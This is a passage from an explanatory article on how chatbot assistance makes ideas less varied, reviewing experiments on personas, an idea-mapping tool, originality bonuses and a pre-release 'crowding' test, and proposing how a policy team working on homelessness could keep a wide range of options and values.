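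Two of the designs backfired. Asking for bolder ideas led GPT-4o to repeat the same kinds of changes, such as adding a scent. Asking for one idea per session did even worse, probably because each session started again from the model's most likely answers. When the model writes a long list, it can take its earlier ideas into account and move on to different ones.

The worst design resembles ten officers each asking a chatbot separately for one good idea. The officers would probably word their requests differently, so they might lose less variety than in the experiment. Still, a team would probably get more variety from one long shared list than from ten short conversations.

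Personas did best in this comparison, but they don't always help. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed GPT-4's ideas from another team's contest on reusing materials, and in all four comparisons the ideas produced with random personas were more alike than those produced without them. More unusual personas, such as Martians, moved GPT-4o's product ideas further from people's ideas, but the new ideas still clustered together. In the test on public comments, personas helped models cover more of what the public had said, but barely helped them make the points a particular group had made.

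The table measures only variety, and greater variety may lower quality. The student ideas least like anything GPT-4 had suggested also appealed less to potential buyers. That matters to a company looking for a bestseller, but a low average rating is a poor reason for a council to ignore an unusual option, since the option may matter greatly to a few people.

Designers could instead generate far more ideas. As the number of GPT-4o ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Someone would also have to read the 1,000 ideas and might well use a model to shorten the list.

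### Tool designers: showing people which ideas are common

People who can't tell that a suggestion is common have little reason to look for another one. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that shows users which answers are common. It collects 12 answers to a user's request from the same model, maps them by meaning, and marks in yellow the zone where most of them fall. The user can then move a slider to generate answers further from the common ones.

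The slider worked as intended in tests without users. For creative prompts, the strong setting nearly doubled the average distance from the centre of the common answers, from 0.27 to 0.50. The new answers also differed more from one another, so they had not just clustered around a different point. But across all types of prompt, similarity between the answer and the original request fell from 0.56 with the slider at zero to 0.48 at the strong setting, so some of the added variety may have come from less relevant answers.

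Sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative work then rated ready-made answers without knowing which setting had produced them. They found answers from the strong setting more useful than ordinary ones (3.6 versus 3.1 out of 5) and more coherent (3.9 versus 3.5).

The map was less successful. Before the researchers explained it, only four of the 16 understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. People who make that mistake could use the map to choose the most common idea, making the group's ideas even more alike. Khan and Wester recommend labelling the zone "common" to prevent this.

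Nobody in the study wrote anything with the tool, so the study can't show whether a group that used it would produce more varied ideas. The map shows only what one model tends to answer, so an officer might avoid the yellow zone and still propose exactly what three colleagues had already written.

### Institutions: rewarding originality

Employers and competition organisers can change how much they reward originality. In both of their experiments, Jo and Raghavan told half the participants that the most original entries would earn a bonus. The others could earn one by meeting a standard for technical quality, such as clear organisation or accurate product information. Within each half, some people wrote alone and others used GPT-5 Mini.

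To measure how much the originality bonus helped, they compared the effect of AI under the two kinds of bonus:

$$\text{share offset}=1-\frac{S_{\text{AI, originality}}-S_{\text{alone, originality}}}{S_{\text{AI, quality}}-S_{\text{alone, quality}}}$$

Each *S* is the average similarity among the texts in one group. With one common embedding model, AI-assisted pitches were 0.117 more similar to each other than unaided pitches were under the quality bonus, but only 0.030 more similar under the originality bonus. The share offset is therefore about 74 percent (1 − 0.030/0.117). A share of 0 percent would mean that the originality bonus didn't change the effect of AI, and 100 percent would mean that AI users' texts were as varied as those of people writing alone for the same bonus.

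The share for the pitches was 66 to 79 percent when measured with four general-purpose embedding models, but these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 74 percent figure runs from 39 to 109 percent. Two measures designed to capture writing style gave only 8 and 28 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The effect on stories was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because that experiment had half as many participants.

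People offered a bonus for originality still used the chatbot, but copied less from it than people offered a bonus for quality. In the typical pitch, 67 percent of the three-word sequences came from the AI's answers under the originality bonus, compared with 87 percent under the quality bonus. The originality group put hardly any more effort into their prompts, so most of the added variety probably came from their own editing.

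Pitches written for the originality bonus had somewhat lower technical quality, as scored by another language model. Worse writing doesn't explain the whole gain in variety, because these pitches were still more varied when the researchers compared only pitches with the same quality score. However, only the top entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the other bonus, so competition may have contributed to the effect.

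A council that rewarded only originality might get unusual options that nobody wants, or arguments for positions that the writers don't hold. It could instead reward options that meet needs the existing list overlooks. The experiment tested a different incentive, so the effect could differ.

### Developers: testing a model before release

Experiments with people take time and money, so developers can't easily run one for every version of a model. Azad and Baten propose a cheaper test of what they call crowding, meaning how often or how closely a model's answers overlap. A developer collects many separate answers to the same task and compares the overlap among them with the overlap among answers from people who worked without AI:

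$$\rho=\frac{1-\kappa_{\text{model}}}{1-\kappa_{\text{people}}},\qquad \Delta=\max(0,\ \kappa_{\text{model}}-\kappa_{\text{people}})$$

Each *κ* is the average overlap between two answers from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1. *ρ* is the ratio of model to human diversity described earlier. The comparison with humans accounts for tasks on which people also often repeat each other. If *ρ* is at least 1, there is no excess crowding, and Δ is zero.

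Suppose two officers working alone propose the same option 20 percent of the time, and two separate answers from a model match 25 percent of the time. Then *ρ* is 0.94 and the excess, Δ, is only 0.05. Azad and Baten estimate the chance that this excess makes a user's idea overlap with at least one other user's as 1 − *e*^(−*n*Δ), where *n* is the number of other users. The chance rises from about 5 percent with one other user to 61 percent with 19.

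In a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, with 50 answers per task, all three models fell below a ratio of 1 on every type of task. Higher temperatures and a mixture of 32 personality profiles could bring the answers closer to human variety, so developers could use the test to compare settings as well as models.

The test doesn't measure what people do with the answers. Jo and Raghavan's participants removed much of the extra similarity in the drafts, and the amount depended on the task and the bonus. Two tools with the same crowding score could therefore have quite different effects on a council.

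A model can also score well while missing options that people suggest, because the test doesn't compare the model's answers with people's. Suppose people's answers divide evenly among shelter beds, rent subsidies, permanent flats and a zoning change, while a model's divide evenly among a winter shelter, a helpline, a day centre and an app that shows free beds. Two answers from the same source match 25 percent of the time in both cases, so *ρ* is 1, yet the model never suggests subsidies, flats or the zoning change. A developer who cared about policy options would need to check which human answers the model had left out.

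### Why varied wording does not guarantee varied values

Several of these methods could make a list look more diverse without adding any values to it. In Jo and Raghavan's study, participants' edits made AI-assisted stories almost as varied in wording as unaided ones, but the AI-assisted stories were still more alike on most measures based on embeddings. Khan and Wester similarly acknowledge that their measure of originality can't distinguish new ideas from new ways of expressing old ones.

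Even options that differ in substance can serve the same value. Suppose a model answers the council's question as three different people. As a nurse, it suggests a shelter with a medical room; as a shopkeeper, moving the shelter away from the high street; and as a student, an app for booking beds. These options are distinct and share little wording, so they would probably get a good diversity score. But all three rest on the assumption that people sleeping outside should go to a shelter, and none gives weight to their freedom to refuse.

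Changing the persona in a prompt does not necessarily change which value the options prioritise. The council could instead vary the priority directly, for example by asking for one set of options that protects people's freedom to refuse help, another that puts safety first and a third that burdens neighbours as little as possible. This would apply the constraint design from the product study to values, and it resembles Keeney's advice to start from objectives. Coders would still have to check whether the options served the requested values, since a model could easily describe another shelter as a way to increase freedom.

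### How a policy team could apply these findings

The following procedure is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it with a policy team. Suppose six officers have to draw up options for reducing homelessness.

1. **Each officer makes a list alone.** They write down their options and the value each one is meant to serve before anyone opens a chatbot. The team keeps these lists, and every option on them goes into the pool.
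2. **The team collects problems from people affected.** For example, an outreach worker reports that some people avoid the shelter because it doesn't admit dogs, and that others work at night and need somewhere to sleep during the day.
3. **One officer asks a model for a long shared list.** The request includes the problems from step 2 and asks for several solutions to each, under different priorities. The other officers can have a chatbot question them about their own options, but they don't let it rewrite them.
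4. **The team merges duplicates and sorts the options.** It labels each one by course of action, by the value it serves and by who would bear the cost.
5. **The team checks for missing stakeholders.** Only then does it shorten the list.

Steps 1 and 2 are the best supported. Keeping the lists people wrote without the model prevents its suggestions from replacing their own, and starting from problems that people had identified worked well in the product study. The priorities in step 3 are more speculative because the constraints in that study concerned product features rather than values.

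For the stakeholder check, the team could fill in a table like this one, which uses invented entries:

| Group affected | Option it would probably prefer | Who proposed it | Has anyone in the group confirmed this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sleeping outside | Permanent flats without conditions | Two officers | Yes |
| People who work at night | Shelter with daytime beds | Model, from an outreach worker's report | Yes |
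| Neighbours | Ban on camping in parks | Model | No |
| Shelter staff | None | – | No |

The team's list, however long, has options for only three of the four groups. The team should fill the empty row by calling a few of the shelter's staff instead of asking a model to play the part of one. It should also call some neighbours, because some may care more about having public toilets nearby than about a ban, and the team could otherwise rely on the model's guess about their views.

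The team can use the saved lists to check its own work. If an option from step 1 is missing from the final list, someone should be able to say why the team dropped it. The team can also count how many options came only from officers and how many only from the model, to see whether the model added to the range or mostly repeated it.

The table includes only groups that someone thought to list. When officers call the people on it, they could also ask who else the policy would affect. Shelter staff might mention the volunteers who run a soup kitchen in the park, and those volunteers might know of families who sleep in their cars and never come to the shelter.
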